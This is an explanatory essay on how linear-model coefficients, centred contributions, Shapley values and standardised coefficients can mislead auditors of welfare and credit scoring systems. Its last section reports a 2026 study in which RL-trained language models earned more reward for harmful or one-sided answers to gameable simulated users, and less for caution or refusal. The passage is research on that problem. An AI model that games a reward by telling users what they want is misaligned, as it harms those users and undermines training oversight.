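Knol and colleagues describe a trial of breathing support for very preterm infants. In one subgroup, the odds ratio for a bad outcome was 0.49, a large apparent benefit, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.17 to 1.39, so the data were also compatible with no effect or with harm. In the Carnegie Mellon example, full-time work has a coefficient of 5.2 compared with no work, with a p-value of 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-values depend on the reference category too, because changing it changes the comparison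 being tested. For part-time work, they range from 0.001 to 0.04.

Statistical significance matters when a court asks whether an agency had good evidence for using a feature, but not when an investigator explains a score, because a deployed model computes the score using even the coefficients that are probably noise.

### The scikit-learn wage example

The documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, illustrates several of these problems in *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*. The example predicts hourly wages using a 1985 survey of 534 American workers. The model has 19 coefficients because each category of race, occupation and sector gets its own.

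Not being a union member has the largest coefficient in the page's raw list. When each coefficient is multiplied by its feature's standard deviation, age, experience and education become the three most influential features. The table below repeats this calculation for five features, using standard deviations from the whole survey (own arithmetic).

| Feature | Raw coefficient | Rank among 19 | Standard deviation | Coefficient × standard deviation |
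|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a union member | **−0.117** | 1 | 0.38 | −0.045 |
| Male | 0.091 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| Years of education | 0.055 | 6 | 2.6 | 0.143 |
| Years of experience | 0.035 | 8 | 12.4 | **0.433** |
| Age in years | −0.031 | 13 | 11.7 | −0.362 |

The page itself gets the units wrong. It gives the education coefficient as an extra 0.055 dollars an hour for each year of education, but the model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage, so each year multiplies the predicted wage by 10^0.055, or about 1.13. For a worker earning $5.10 an hour, that is an increase of about 68 cents rather than 5.5. The scikit-learn developers kept the wording in a newer edition. The error doesn't affect the ranking, but it shows that even specialists can lose track of what a coefficient measures.

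The page next checks how stable the coefficients are. It splits the data into five parts and fits the model five times, leaving out a different part each time, then repeats this with new splits until it has 25 models. Some of them give experience a positive coefficient and age a negative one, while others do the reverse, because the two features are so strongly correlated that the data barely separate their effects. The ranking after scaling therefore describes the fitted model correctly but gives little evidence of whether age or experience raises wages.

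### Penalties and feature scale

Developers often fit models with a penalty on large coefficients, which makes the estimates more stable. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. The lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, which can set some coefficients to exactly zero.

Changing a feature's units changes its coefficient, but it changes the predictions only if the model is fitted with a penalty on coefficient size. An income effect of −0.0004 per euro adds almost nothing to a ridge penalty, while the same effect written as −0.4 per thousand euros adds a million times as much, so the penalty shrinks it more.

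The usual remedy is to standardise the features before fitting. The scikit-learn wage example standardises the three numerical features and then sets the penalty strength by cross-validation. With ridge, the coefficients of age and experience shrink in magnitude and are both positive, and the predictions are about as good as before. The lasso keeps only one of these two features, although the other may still be related to wages.

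After standardising, the coefficients for numerical features refer to a change of one standard deviation, while those for union membership and sex still refer to a change from 0 to 1. An investigator who receives a list of coefficients from a developer therefore has to find out whether the software scaled the features first.

Standardising also treats common and rare features differently. Larsson and Wallin derive formulas for how much each penalty shrinks the coefficient of a yes-or-no feature, assuming uncorrelated features. The next table applies their formulas to two features, each with a true coefficient of 1, assuming no noise, 1,000 observations and a penalty strength of 100 (own calculations).

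| Method | Feature present in 50% of cases | Feature present in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, no scaling | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Ridge, divided by standard deviation | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Lasso, no scaling | 0.60 | **0** |
| Lasso, divided by standard deviation | 0.80 | **0** |
| Lasso, divided by variance | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Standardising treats the two features equally under ridge, but the lasso still removes the rare one. Dividing each feature by its variance would fix this but make the estimates for rare features much noisier. On one real dataset, Larsson and Wallin found that the five largest lasso coefficients after standardising all became zero when they instead divided each feature by its maximum absolute value.

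The choice of reference category also matters under a penalty, although it doesn't affect the predictions of an ordinary regression. *Sparse modeling of categorial explanatory variables* (2011) points out that the lasso shrinks each category towards the reference the analyst chose. If CNAF had used a lasso with "no earnings" as the reference, the penalty would have pulled the best-paid households' coefficient towards that of households without earnings. With the best-paid households as the reference, it would have pulled every other group towards them, so the choice could have changed the scores. *Modeling with Categorical Features via Exact Fusion and Sparsity Regularisation* (2026) proposes a method that by default uses the data to determine which categories get a coefficient of zero.

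## What does coefficient times value show, and when does it mislead?

Raw coefficients are the same for every claimant, so they can't explain one person's score on their own. The obvious next step is to multiply each value in that person's file by its coefficient. For the invented welfare claimant, this gives 1.8 for months and 1.0 for late declarations, which, added to the intercept, equal her score.

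Because the sum is exact, an auditor can go through a score line by line and check whether the office applied its own formula. If a clerk had typed 600 months instead of 60, the months term would be 18 and the auditor would spot it at once. Lenders have long used sums like this. A traditional scorecard multiplies a value for each characteristic of a credit record by a coefficient to get that characteristic's contribution to the score (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*).

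But terms can add up to the right total and still be meaningless one by one.

### The baseline of zero

Each term measures a feature's contribution relative to a value of zero. For late declarations, zero means a clean record, which is a sensible baseline. For other features, zero is impossible or arbitrary, so the size of the term is arbitrary too.

Suppose the office adds age to its model, with a coefficient of −0.02 per year. For a 41-year-old, the term is −0.02 × 41 = −0.82, which compares her with a newborn. Now suppose the developers use year of birth instead, because the database stores that. She was born in 1985, and the coefficient becomes +0.02, since a later birth year means a younger person. The term is now 0.02 × 1985 = +39.7, which compares her with someone born in the year 0.

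Age in 2026 is 2026 minus the birth year, so

−0.02 × age = −0.02 × (2026 − birth year) = −40.52 + 0.02 × birth year

The −40.52 becomes part of the intercept, so every claimant's score stays the same. But a chart of the terms would now show that birth year raises the score, where age had lowered it, and that it is 22 times as important as 60 months on the benefit. An investigator could conclude that the claimant's age lowered her score or that it was the main reason she was flagged, depending only on whether the office stores age or birth year.

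### Features that are absent

Any coefficient times zero is zero, so a feature that a person lacks contributes nothing by this measure. A claimant with no late declarations gets a term of 0 for them, although her clean record lowers her score by 0.2 relative to the average claimant. The French lone parent's lack of earnings contributed nothing to her score for the same reason.

Giving an absent feature a term of 0 is most misleading when having the feature would have helped the person. Suppose a lender's model of default risk subtracts 0.9 from the score of anyone with a guarantor. An applicant without one gets a term of 0, so the reasons for her refusal don't include the missing guarantor, even if a guarantor would have got her the loan. The lender could get the same predictions by coding the feature as "no guarantor", with a coefficient of +0.9 and an intercept 0.9 lower, and the same applicant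 would then have a term of +0.9.

Length of credit history has a similar problem. A longer history usually lowers the predicted risk, so the coefficient is negative. Since the length itself can't be negative, coefficient times value is never above zero, and even a very short history will never be listed as a reason for refusing an applicant.

Software that fills in a missing income with 0 treats "unknown" as "none", a mistake that CNAF avoided by giving unknown earnings their own category. Sudjianto and Burakov similarly distinguish leaving out someone's credit-card information from assuming a zero balance. Their method averages over the balances of people whose records are otherwise the same.

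### Choosing the baseline openly

The remedy is to pick a baseline and explain the gap between two scores. Write out the score of the person, with values x, and that of the baseline, with values b, and subtract one from the other. The intercept is in both and cancels:

score(x) − score(b) = β₁(x₁ − b₁) + β₂(x₂ − b₂) + …

Each term β(x − b) is a centred contribution. The standardised contribution is the special case in which the baseline is the population mean.

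Centred contributions don't depend on how the developers code a feature. Suppose they replace x with a + c·x, where a moves the zero point and c changes the unit. The coefficient has to become β/c if the predictions are to stay the same, and the baseline value becomes a + c·b. The contribution is then

(β/c) × [(a + c·x) − (a + c·b)] = β(x − b)

If the average claimant is 45, and so was born in 1981, the 41-year-old's contribution is −0.02 × (41 − 45) = 0.08 with age and 0.02 × (1985 − 1981) = 0.08 with birth year. Being slightly younger than average raised her score by a small amount. Subtracting the average also makes the contribution independent of the choice of reference category, because a new reference shifts the coefficients of all the categories by the same amount.

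Recoding that mixes features can change their contributions without changing the score. Suppose a score contains −0.4 × income + 0.6 × rent, both in thousands of euros. If the developers replace rent with the income left after rent, the same score is 0.2 × income − 0.6 × income left. The coefficient of income changes sign and the two contributions change, but their sum does not. An investigator can report the sum for the group instead. Sudjianto and Burakov do this with credit limit, balance and utilisation, because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit.

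### The link to Shapley values

Many explanation tools report Shapley values, which come from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the rule to single predictions, and in 2017 Lundberg and Lee developed it into SHAP, a widely used method. To explain a person's score, one starts from the average score and reveals the person's features one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected score when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders.

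The welfare model has only two features, so we can reveal them in two orders. The average score is −2.6. If we reveal the claimant's months first, the expected score rises to −2.0, and revealing her late declarations then raises it to −1.2. If we reveal the late declarations first, the expected score rises to −1.8, and revealing the months then raises it to −1.2. In both orders, months add 0.6 and late declarations add 0.8.

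The order makes no difference because the model is linear and the calculation treats the features as independent. We therefore learn nothing about someone's late declarations from her months, and revealing a feature only replaces its average term, β × mean, with her own, β·x. The change is β(x − mean) in every order, so the average over orders is the same. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives the general proof, and *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2021) states the same formula for SHAP. An investigator with a linear model can therefore calculate these values from the coefficients and the feature means, without special software. When the features are correlated, the expected score can be defined in more than one way, and the definitions can give different answers.

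The starting point is the average score, which does not correspond to the average probability. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of two equally likely scores, 0 and 4. Their average is 2, but the corresponding probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, average 0.74, which converts back to a score of 1.05.

### What US credit law compares

Even after centring, the investigator must decide whom to compare the person with. American lenders face this decision whenever they refuse a loan, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle the applicant to the specific reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, according to which people should learn, for example, that they had not lived in the area long enough or had recently changed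 jobs.

The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, in the version effective July 21, 2026, contains the official interpretation of section 1002.9(b)(2). Lenders who follow the commentary in good faith are protected from civil liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It requires them to disclose the principal reasons for an adverse decision, and although it sets no number, it says that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must describe factors that the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason because its link to creditworthiness is hard to see (the commentary's example is the age of a car).

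The commentary describes two methods for choosing the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either one.

Both methods use centred contributions. In a linear model, the applicant's score on a factor is β·x and the group's average is β·mean, so the difference is β(x − mean). The commentary applies to scores where more points are better. In a model of default risk, the signs are reversed, so the reasons are the largest positive contributions. Coefficient times value doesn't qualify in general, because it can never give "short credit history" as a reason.

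### One refusal, five baselines

An invented lender refuses anyone with a default probability above 10%, which is equivalent to a score above −2.20. Its model has an intercept of −4. The lender refuses a woman whose score is −1.32, equivalent to a probability of 21%. The table compares her with all applicants, with those the lender only just approved, with a typical approved applicant (the median on each feature) and with a male colleague whom the lender approved.

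| Feature | Coefficient | Applicant | All applicants | Just approved | Typical approved | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation, % | 0.02 | 70 | 40 | 52 | 22 | 65 |
| Late payments, past two years | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0 | 2 |
| Years of credit history | −0.08 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 13 | 20 |
| Loan applications, past six months | 0.2 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Score | | −1.32 | −3.59 | −2.24 | −4.40 | −2.90 |

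Her contributions from each baseline are as follows, with coefficient times value in the first column of numbers:

| Feature | From zero | From all applicants | From just approved | From typical approved | From colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | **1.40** | 0.60 | **0.36** | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Late payments | 1.00 | **0.75** | 0.30 | **1.00** | 0 |
| Credit history | −0.32 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.72 | **1.28** |
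| Loan applications | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Total gap | 2.68 | 2.27 | 0.92 | 3.08 | 1.58 |

Her four years of credit history count in her favour under coefficient times value but against her in every other column, because four years is short compared with the histories of the people the lender deals with.

Suppose the lender's letter gives the applicant two reasons. If the lender compares her with all applicants, the reasons are late payments and credit history. If it compares her with those who were narrowly approved, they are credit utilisation and late payments. The commentary accepts both methods, but the two letters would suggest different changes to her. Cutting her utilisation from 70% to 26% would get her under the threshold with nothing else changed, whereas she would have to wait another 11 years to get there through credit history alone. The commentary's passage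 on methods does not require the lender to tell her which comparison it used.

Applicants who were barely approved also have short histories and late payments, so those features explain less of the gap between her and them. These applicants seem the better baseline for explaining a refusal, because the comparison shows what separates her from people just across the threshold. Comparing her with the average of all applicants explains why her score is unusual, which is a slightly different question. The typical approved applicant is far from the threshold, so comparing her with that person makes all her weaknesses look large, including some that wouldn't have led to a refusal.

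If she suspects discrimination, the comparison with her colleague matters, because the commentary's examples of unequal treatment compare "similarly situated" people of different groups. He has the same number of late payments as she does, so late payments contribute nothing to the gap of 1.58, and credit history contributes 1.28. Her lawyer would then ask whether women in general have shorter credit histories and whether the lender may use that feature. She would now find that use harder to challenge. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reports that a rule of April 2026 removed liability for disparate impact from Regulation B. A neutral feature that hurts women more now breaches the regulation only if the lender intended it as a stand-in for sex. Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*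 notes that the rule changes neither the Fair Housing Act nor state law.

### Ideal applicants and nearest approvals

Lenders also use baselines that the commentary doesn't mention. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), risk modellers at the bank Wells Fargo, start from the same formula, β(x − b), with an approved reference point as the baseline. They report that this point is commonly set at or near the maximum of each predictor, but they think a percentile such as the median would arguably be more reasonable. The invented case supports their view. Compared with an ideal applicant with 40 years of history and zeros on everything else, the woman's credit history contributes 2.88, twice as much as her utilisation. With a baseline like this, a feature with a long range would dominate most refusals.

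Another option they give for the reference point is the nearest point on the boundary between approval and refusal, because it shows the applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval. They warn that the boundary is an estimate, and that a different reference point for each applicant is hard to explain to customers.

In a linear model, using the nearest point on the boundary as the baseline b gives every refused applicant the same ranking of features. The shortest line to the boundary runs in the direction of the coefficients, so the distance x − b on each feature is proportional to β, and the contribution β(x − b) is proportional to β². In the invented model, late payments would account for 84% of everyone's gap (ignoring that they come in whole numbers). The ranking also depends on the units. If the lender recorded utilisation as a fraction instead of a percentage, its coefficient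 would be 2, and utilisation would account for 93% of the gap. The lender would have to put the features on a common scale before measuring distance, and that scale would partly determine the reasons.

Nair and colleagues also suggest changing only the features that applicants can realistically influence. This gives useful advice, but it assigns the whole gap to those features by construction, so it isn't enough on its own for a notice that has to state the actual reasons for a refusal.

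### How often the baseline changes the main reason

Sudjianto and Burakov measured the effect on simulated credit records. They trained a nonlinear model made of many decision trees and explained its scores with a version of the Shapley value that uses real approved records as baselines. In each of five runs, they compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 applicants just on the approved side of the threshold. They first drew the 50 at random from that group and then chose the 50 most similar to the refused applicant.

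Changing the comparison group gave 32% of the refused applicants a different main reason. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulated data, while keeping the comparison records fixed, did so for only about 7%. The choice of comparison group therefore mattered more than the model's errors, at least on simulated data with a well-fitted model.

One of Sudjianto and Burakov's applicants had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her credit limit. Compared with the random group, her overdue payments contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76 (other features offset part of it), and her credit use contributed −0.07, because that group also used 53% of their limits. The 50 applicants most similar to her all had overdue payments, but they used only 27% of their limits on average. Compared with them, her credit use contributed 1.14 and her overdue payments 0.61.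 Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change between groups was unusually large. They treat the choice of group as a policy decision that the Shapley formula doesn't determine.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB also published guidance on credit refusals by algorithms. Circular 2022-03 dealt with lenders that use complex algorithms, and it covered artificial intelligence and machine learning in any part of a credit decision, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*. Circular 2023-03 dealt with the proper use of the regulation's sample forms. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

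The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation of how the rules apply to complex models. The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the act and Regulation B, and the commentary still describes both comparison methods. The main changes in the April 2026 rule concern other parts of the regulation. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

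Some states are adding their own duties. Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks will have to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them a loan, and let them correct mistakes. A refused applicant could then check the values in her file, but she would also need the coefficients and a baseline to work out each value's contribution.

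## What does a standardised contribution show, and when does it mislead?

Centred contributions explain one person's score. For a whole population, an auditor needs one figure per feature, usually the standardised coefficient, β·SD. Its size is the standard deviation of the term β·x across claimants, because multiplying x by β also multiplies each claimant's distance from the mean by β. In the invented office, this standard deviation is 0.9 for months and 0.4 for late declarations. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), which presents a method for building models out of many if-then rules, describes it as a commonly used measure of importance for linear models. *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010) points out that when features are correlated, standardised coefficients don't split the variance a regression explains among the features.

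King objects that standardising adds no information. He argues that if we can't compare an apple with an opinion about doctors, we can't compare their standard deviations either. This is a good objection when the question is how apples and opinions affect people's health. It has less force when an auditor compares two terms in a scoring model's sum. Both terms are already in log-odds, so the auditor doesn't have to believe that 30 months and 0.8 late declarations are equal amounts of anything.

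A standardised coefficient doesn't show whether a feature makes the model more accurate. *On the uses and abuses of regression models* (2023) asks "importance for what purpose?" If the purpose is prediction, it recommends comparing the model's predictive performance with and without the feature. A feature could spread people's scores widely but barely improve the predictions, and someone investigating wrongful flags would want to know that.

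### For one case, the standard deviation cancels

Written out, the standardised contribution is:

(β·SD) × z = β·SD × (x − mean)/SD = β(x − mean)

For any one person, standardising a variable gives the same contribution as only centring it. Suppose a second office uses the same formula and its claimants also average 40 months, but with an SD of 10 instead of 30. Someone with 60 months then has a z-score of 2 instead of 0.67, but the standardised coefficient is 0.3 instead of 0.9. The contribution is 0.6 in both offices, so 60 months raises the score above the average by the same amount, even though it is much more unusual in the second office.

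Multiplying a *raw* coefficient by a z-score gives the wrong contribution. An analyst can easily make this mistake by taking the coefficients from the model's documentation and the z-scores from a spreadsheet. For the claimant, the products are 0.03 × 0.67 = 0.02 for months and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 for late declarations. Her late declarations seem to matter 50 times as much as her months, when the correct contributions are 0.8 and 0.6. The products also depend on the units. If the office recorded years instead of months, the coefficient would be 0.36 but the z-score would still be 0.67, so the product would be 0.24, twelve times as large.

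The opposite mistake is to multiply a standardised coefficient by a raw value, which gives 0.9 × 60 = 54 for months. Adding up the results reveals both errors, because correct contributions sum to the difference between the person's score and the average score, which is 1.4 here.

A similar mistake can change the scores themselves. Suppose the developers fitted the model on standardised features, and the software calculates −2.6 + 0.9 × z(months) + 0.4 × z(late declarations). The means and SDs used to calculate the z-scores are then part of the model. If an engineer later replaces them with figures for current claimants, who average 50 months with an SD of 25, the claimant's z-score for months falls to 0.4 and her score falls from −1.2 to −1.44, which is below the audit threshold, although nothing in her file has changed.

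### The same effect in two populations

Two standardised coefficients (β·SD) can differ because the βs differ or because the SDs differ. The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* demonstrates this with simulated data. In the first simulation, the outcome depends on x and a second feature. The true effect of x is 2.0 in each of two populations, but the SD of x is 5.0 in one and 9.0 in the other. The simulation standardises the coefficient of x in 250 samples at each of ten sample sizes, from 25 to 250. In a second simulation, the true effect is twice as large in one population, but x has a smaller spread there.

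I calculated the values below from the true effects and SDs. The last column uses the textbook version, which also divides by the SD of the outcome.

| Simulation | Population | True effect of x | SD of x | β·SD | β·SD ÷ SD of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10 | 0.58 |
| First | 2 | 2.0 | 9.0 | **18** | **0.79** |
| Second | 1 | 1.0 | 9.0 | **9** | **0.54** |
| Second | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8 | 0.50 |

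In the first simulation, x seems to have a much stronger effect in population 2, though its true effect is the same in both populations. In the second, x seems to have a stronger effect in population 1, though its true effect there is half as large as in population 2. Bigger samples only make these misleading estimates more stable.

The ranking of features within a single model changes too. The second feature has an effect of 2.0 and an SD of 7.0 throughout, so its β·SD is 14. In the first simulation, x ranks below it in population 1 and above it in population 2, even though neither feature's effect per unit changes.

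One unusual case can also inflate a standardised coefficient without changing the raw one. King starts with three observations and adds a fourth that lies exactly on the fitted line but far to the right. The raw coefficient stays at 0.25, while the SD of x rises from 1.16 to 8.39. The textbook standardised coefficient nearly doubles, and β·SD, which is not divided by the SD of y, becomes about seven times as large. In the welfare office, if clerks had entered 600 months in one file out of 100, the SD of months would rise from 30 to about 63 and the standardised coefficient from 0.9 to 1.9.

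A study's design also affects a variable's spread. The statisticians John Fox and Sanford Weisberg liken standardising to using an "elastic ruler". In an example cited by the University of Virginia Library, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland and colleagues compared two studies of cholesterol and heart disease. One included only people aged 40 to 59 at the start, whereas most people in the other were 60 to 75. Cholesterol is related to age, so its SD probably differed between the samples, and standardising made the two coefficients harder to compare.

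These critics all want to measure the strength of a relationship. An auditor of a deployed model can read that strength off the formula and wants to know how the formula affects a particular group of people. If x hardly varies among them, the model separates them less by x, so the standardised contribution should depend on the spread of x. But the auditor can't apply the figure to another population or cite it as proof that the model responds strongly to x. Printing β and the SD next to their product would prevent most misreadings.

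### Yes-or-no features and skewed features

A yes-or-no feature can't change by one standard deviation, because a person either has the feature or doesn't. Analysts therefore often standardise only the numerical features and leave the others at 0 and 1, as in scikit-learn's wage example.

Gelman (2007) points out in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* that dividing numerical features by one SD, while leaving yes-or-no features coded as 0 and 1, gives the yes-or-no features an advantage. If half of the people have a feature, its SD is 0.5, so going from 0 to 1 is a change of two SDs, whereas the coefficient of a numerical feature reflects a change of only one. He recommends dividing numerical features by two SDs, so that their coefficients compare someone one SD above the mean with someone one SD below it.

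The model in his first example predicts how strongly 989 Americans identified with the Republicans rather than the Democrats in 1992, on a scale from 1 to 7. The order of two of its features depends entirely on the scaling. I calculated the second and fourth rows from his rounded figures.

| Scaling | Parents' party | Being African American |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | **−0.98** |
| Parents' party by one SD, race left at 0 and 1 | 0.83 | **−0.98** |
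| Parents' party by two SDs, race left at 0 and 1 (Gelman) | **1.66** | −0.98 |
| Both by one SD | **0.83** | −0.34 |

Gelman's method of scaling by two standard deviations suits yes-or-no features that are close to an even split, but he acknowledges that lopsided ones are difficult. If 10% of people have a feature, two standard deviations are only 0.6, which is less than the full step from 0 to 1. He notes, though, that using the full step might overstate the importance of a rare feature.

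The welfare office's fraud-penalty feature is a more extreme case, with a coefficient of 1.5 and one claimant in 200 affected. Under Gelman's method, the penalty's 1.5 ranks second, between 1.8 for months and 0.8 for late declarations. If the office instead divides all three features by two SDs, the penalty's coefficient falls to 0.2 and ranks last. The first ranking reflects how much a penalty would change one claimant's score, and the second reflects how much penalties make scores differ across the office's claimants. Gelman recommends his method only as a default to print next to the original coefficients, and says that it doesn't solve the problem of comparing different datasets.

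A related problem is that one SD below the mean of a skewed feature can be an impossible value. Suppose 76% of the office's claimants filed no late declarations, 12% filed one, 8% two and 4% three. This gives the mean of 0.4 and the SD of 0.8 used so far, so someone one SD below the mean would have filed −0.4 late declarations.

The University of Virginia Library notes that Greenland and colleagues suggested other measures of spread could be more intuitive for features that don't follow a bell curve. Two such measures are the interquartile range, which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the median distance from the median. Both fail here because more than three quarters of claimants have a value of zero for late declarations, which makes both measures zero. Late declarations would then get an importance of zero, even though they add 1.5 to the scores of 4% of claimants.

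### Standard deviation or average size?

The standardised coefficient is the root mean square of a feature's contributions across a population. The bar charts in SHAP, the Shapley value software, instead show the mean of their absolute values.

For a yes-or-no feature that a share p of people have, the mean is p. Each person with the feature has a centred contribution of β(1 − p), and everyone else has −βp. For a positive β, the two summaries are:

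standard deviation = β × √(p(1 − p))

average absolute contribution = p × β(1 − p) + (1 − p) × βp = β × 2p(1 − p)

The average is 2√(p(1 − p)) times the standard deviation, where p is the share of people who have the feature. The two are equal when half the people have it. The average falls to 60% of the standard deviation at a share of 10%, and to 14% at a share of 0.5%, so ranking by the average puts rare features even lower than ranking by the standard deviation does.

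Suppose the welfare office's model also adds 0.1 for claimants who rent their homes, as half of them do:

| Summary | Fraud penalty (1 in 200) | Renting (1 in 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | **1.5** | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of contributions | **0.11** | 0.05 |
| Average absolute contribution | 0.015 | **0.05** |
| Contribution for someone who has the feature | **1.49** | 0.05 |

*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* measures importance across the whole population by the standard deviation of the contributions, but within subgroups by the average of their absolute sizes. An analyst who applied the subgroup formula to everyone would get 2p(1 − p) and possibly a different ranking. Two auditors could therefore use the same model and data, both report "global importance", and disagree about whether fraud penalties matter more than renting.

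The standard deviation seems the better summary when the harm comes from crossing a threshold. Squaring gives more weight to large contributions, and a contribution of 1.49 is much more likely to push someone over the threshold than one of 0.05. But even the standard deviation makes the penalty for the few people it affects look minor, so an investigator should also report the contribution among those who have the feature.

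### Training data, live data and flagged cases

"The population" can mean the people in the model's training data, the people the organisation now scores, or only those it flagged. The choice rarely arises in textbook examples. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles to Psychological Research Data* (2019), a tutorial, multiplies each coefficient by the sample standard deviation of its term. In its example, the score on a psychology admission test is the most important predictor of students' first-year grades and credits. Only students who enrolled have first-year grades. If the university selected applicants by that test, enrolled students' scores would vary less than those of all applicants, and the same formula would give the test more importance among applicants.

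In a deployed system, the choice can reorder the whole list. Suppose the welfare office's model adds 2 to the score of anyone who receives a housing supplement. The developers trained it on past audits, which had concentrated on recipients of the supplement and on people with untidy paperwork. The figures for the three groups are invented:

| Group | SD of months | SD of late declarations | Share with supplement |
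|---|---|---|---|
| Past audits (training data) | 12 | 1.2 | 50% |
| All current claimants | 30 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Flagged claimants | 20 | 1.0 | 100% |

Multiplying by the coefficients gives three different rankings. The last row contains a different calculation, explained below.

| Measure | Months | Late declarations | Housing supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| β·SD, past audits | 0.36 | 0.60 | **1.00** |
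| β·SD, all current claimants | **0.90** | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| β·SD, flagged claimants | **0.60** | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average flagged claimant minus average claimant | 0.90 | 0.40 | **1.60** |

Every flagged claimant receives the supplement, so it doesn't vary within that group and its standardised coefficient there is zero. Centring on the flagged group's own mean also gives each person a contribution of zero, since β × (1 − 1) = 0. An investigator who computed importance from the flagged files alone would conclude that the supplement played no part, although it added 2 to each of those scores.

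The remedy is to average contributions over the flagged people but measure them from the mean of the wider population. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* does this when it averages contributions over the cases with the highest predictions, measuring each one from the training mean. The last row of the table uses the mean of all current claimants instead and keeps the signs. If flagged claimants average 70 months and 1.2 late declarations, against 40 and 0.4 for everyone, the contributions are 0.03 × 30 = 0.9 for months, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for late declarations and 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6 for the supplement. They add up to 2.9, the gap between the two groups' average scores. An auditor needs this row to see whom the system singles out, and the row for all current claimants to see how widely it spreads people's scores today. The training data can replace the row for all current claimants only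 if the population has stayed the same.

### Which responses did a reward model favour?

Researchers also use standardised coefficients to study language models. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 language models with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high reward. Another language model played the user and gave each response a reward from 1 to 10. Some simulated users were "gameable", meaning they wanted to hear something harmful or one-sided, such as a reason to drink.

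The three environments were Therapy Talk, where the model was a therapy chatbot; Action Advice, where it was a general chatbot that people asked about risky behaviour; and Political QA, where it was an assistant that answered political questions. A separate judge scored how far each response encouraged the harmful behaviour or took the user's political side.

To find out what had earned the reward, Eshuijs and colleagues fitted a linear regression in each environment, using a total of 15,636 responses to gameable users. The features were the harm score and nine properties of the text, including cautious phrases, refusals, referrals to a professional, questions and bullet points. They standardised every feature and the reward within each environment, so a coefficient is the number of SDs the reward changes when the feature rises by one SD. They estimated uncertainty from 600 resamples of the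 11 models rather than of individual responses, because responses from the same model may be very similar.

The harm score had the largest coefficient in Action Advice and Political QA, and the second largest in Therapy Talk, after cautious phrases. Cautious phrases and refusals lowered the reward in all three environments. Words such as "however" raised the reward in Political QA, which surprised the researchers because they had expected these users to dislike nuance. When they read the responses, they found that many mentioned the opposing view first and then argued for the user's.

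The standardised coefficients hide how much reward was at stake. The reward's SD was 2.73 points in Political QA but only 0.84 in Action Advice. In a regression on the harm score alone, the size of the standardised coefficient is the square root of the share of variance explained, so it is possible to convert it back into points (own arithmetic in the last two columns):

| Environment | SD of reward | Variance explained by harm score alone | With text features | Reward SDs per SD of harm score | Reward points per SD of harm score |
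|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | 0.91 | 5% | 24% | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Action Advice | 0.84 | 29% | 48% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Political QA | 2.73 | 65% | 70% | **0.81** | **2.20** |

The harm score matters 1.5 times as much in Political QA as in Action Advice on the standardised scale, but almost five times as much in raw points. Eshuijs and colleagues standardised the reward because they thought a raw point would mean something different in each environment. This choice is defensible because the simulated users were given different instructions, but readers should see both results.

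Standardising the harm score also hides the reward for each additional point of harm. An SD of harm was worth 0.21 points in Therapy Talk and 0.45 in Action Advice, but the reward per point of harm would have been the same in both if the SD of harm scores in Therapy Talk were 47% of that in Action Advice. This is the same problem as in the Virginia simulation, but with real model outputs. The researchers caution that the harm score's low explanatory power in Therapy Talk could mean that the models produced safer responses there, not that the simulated user rewarded harm less.

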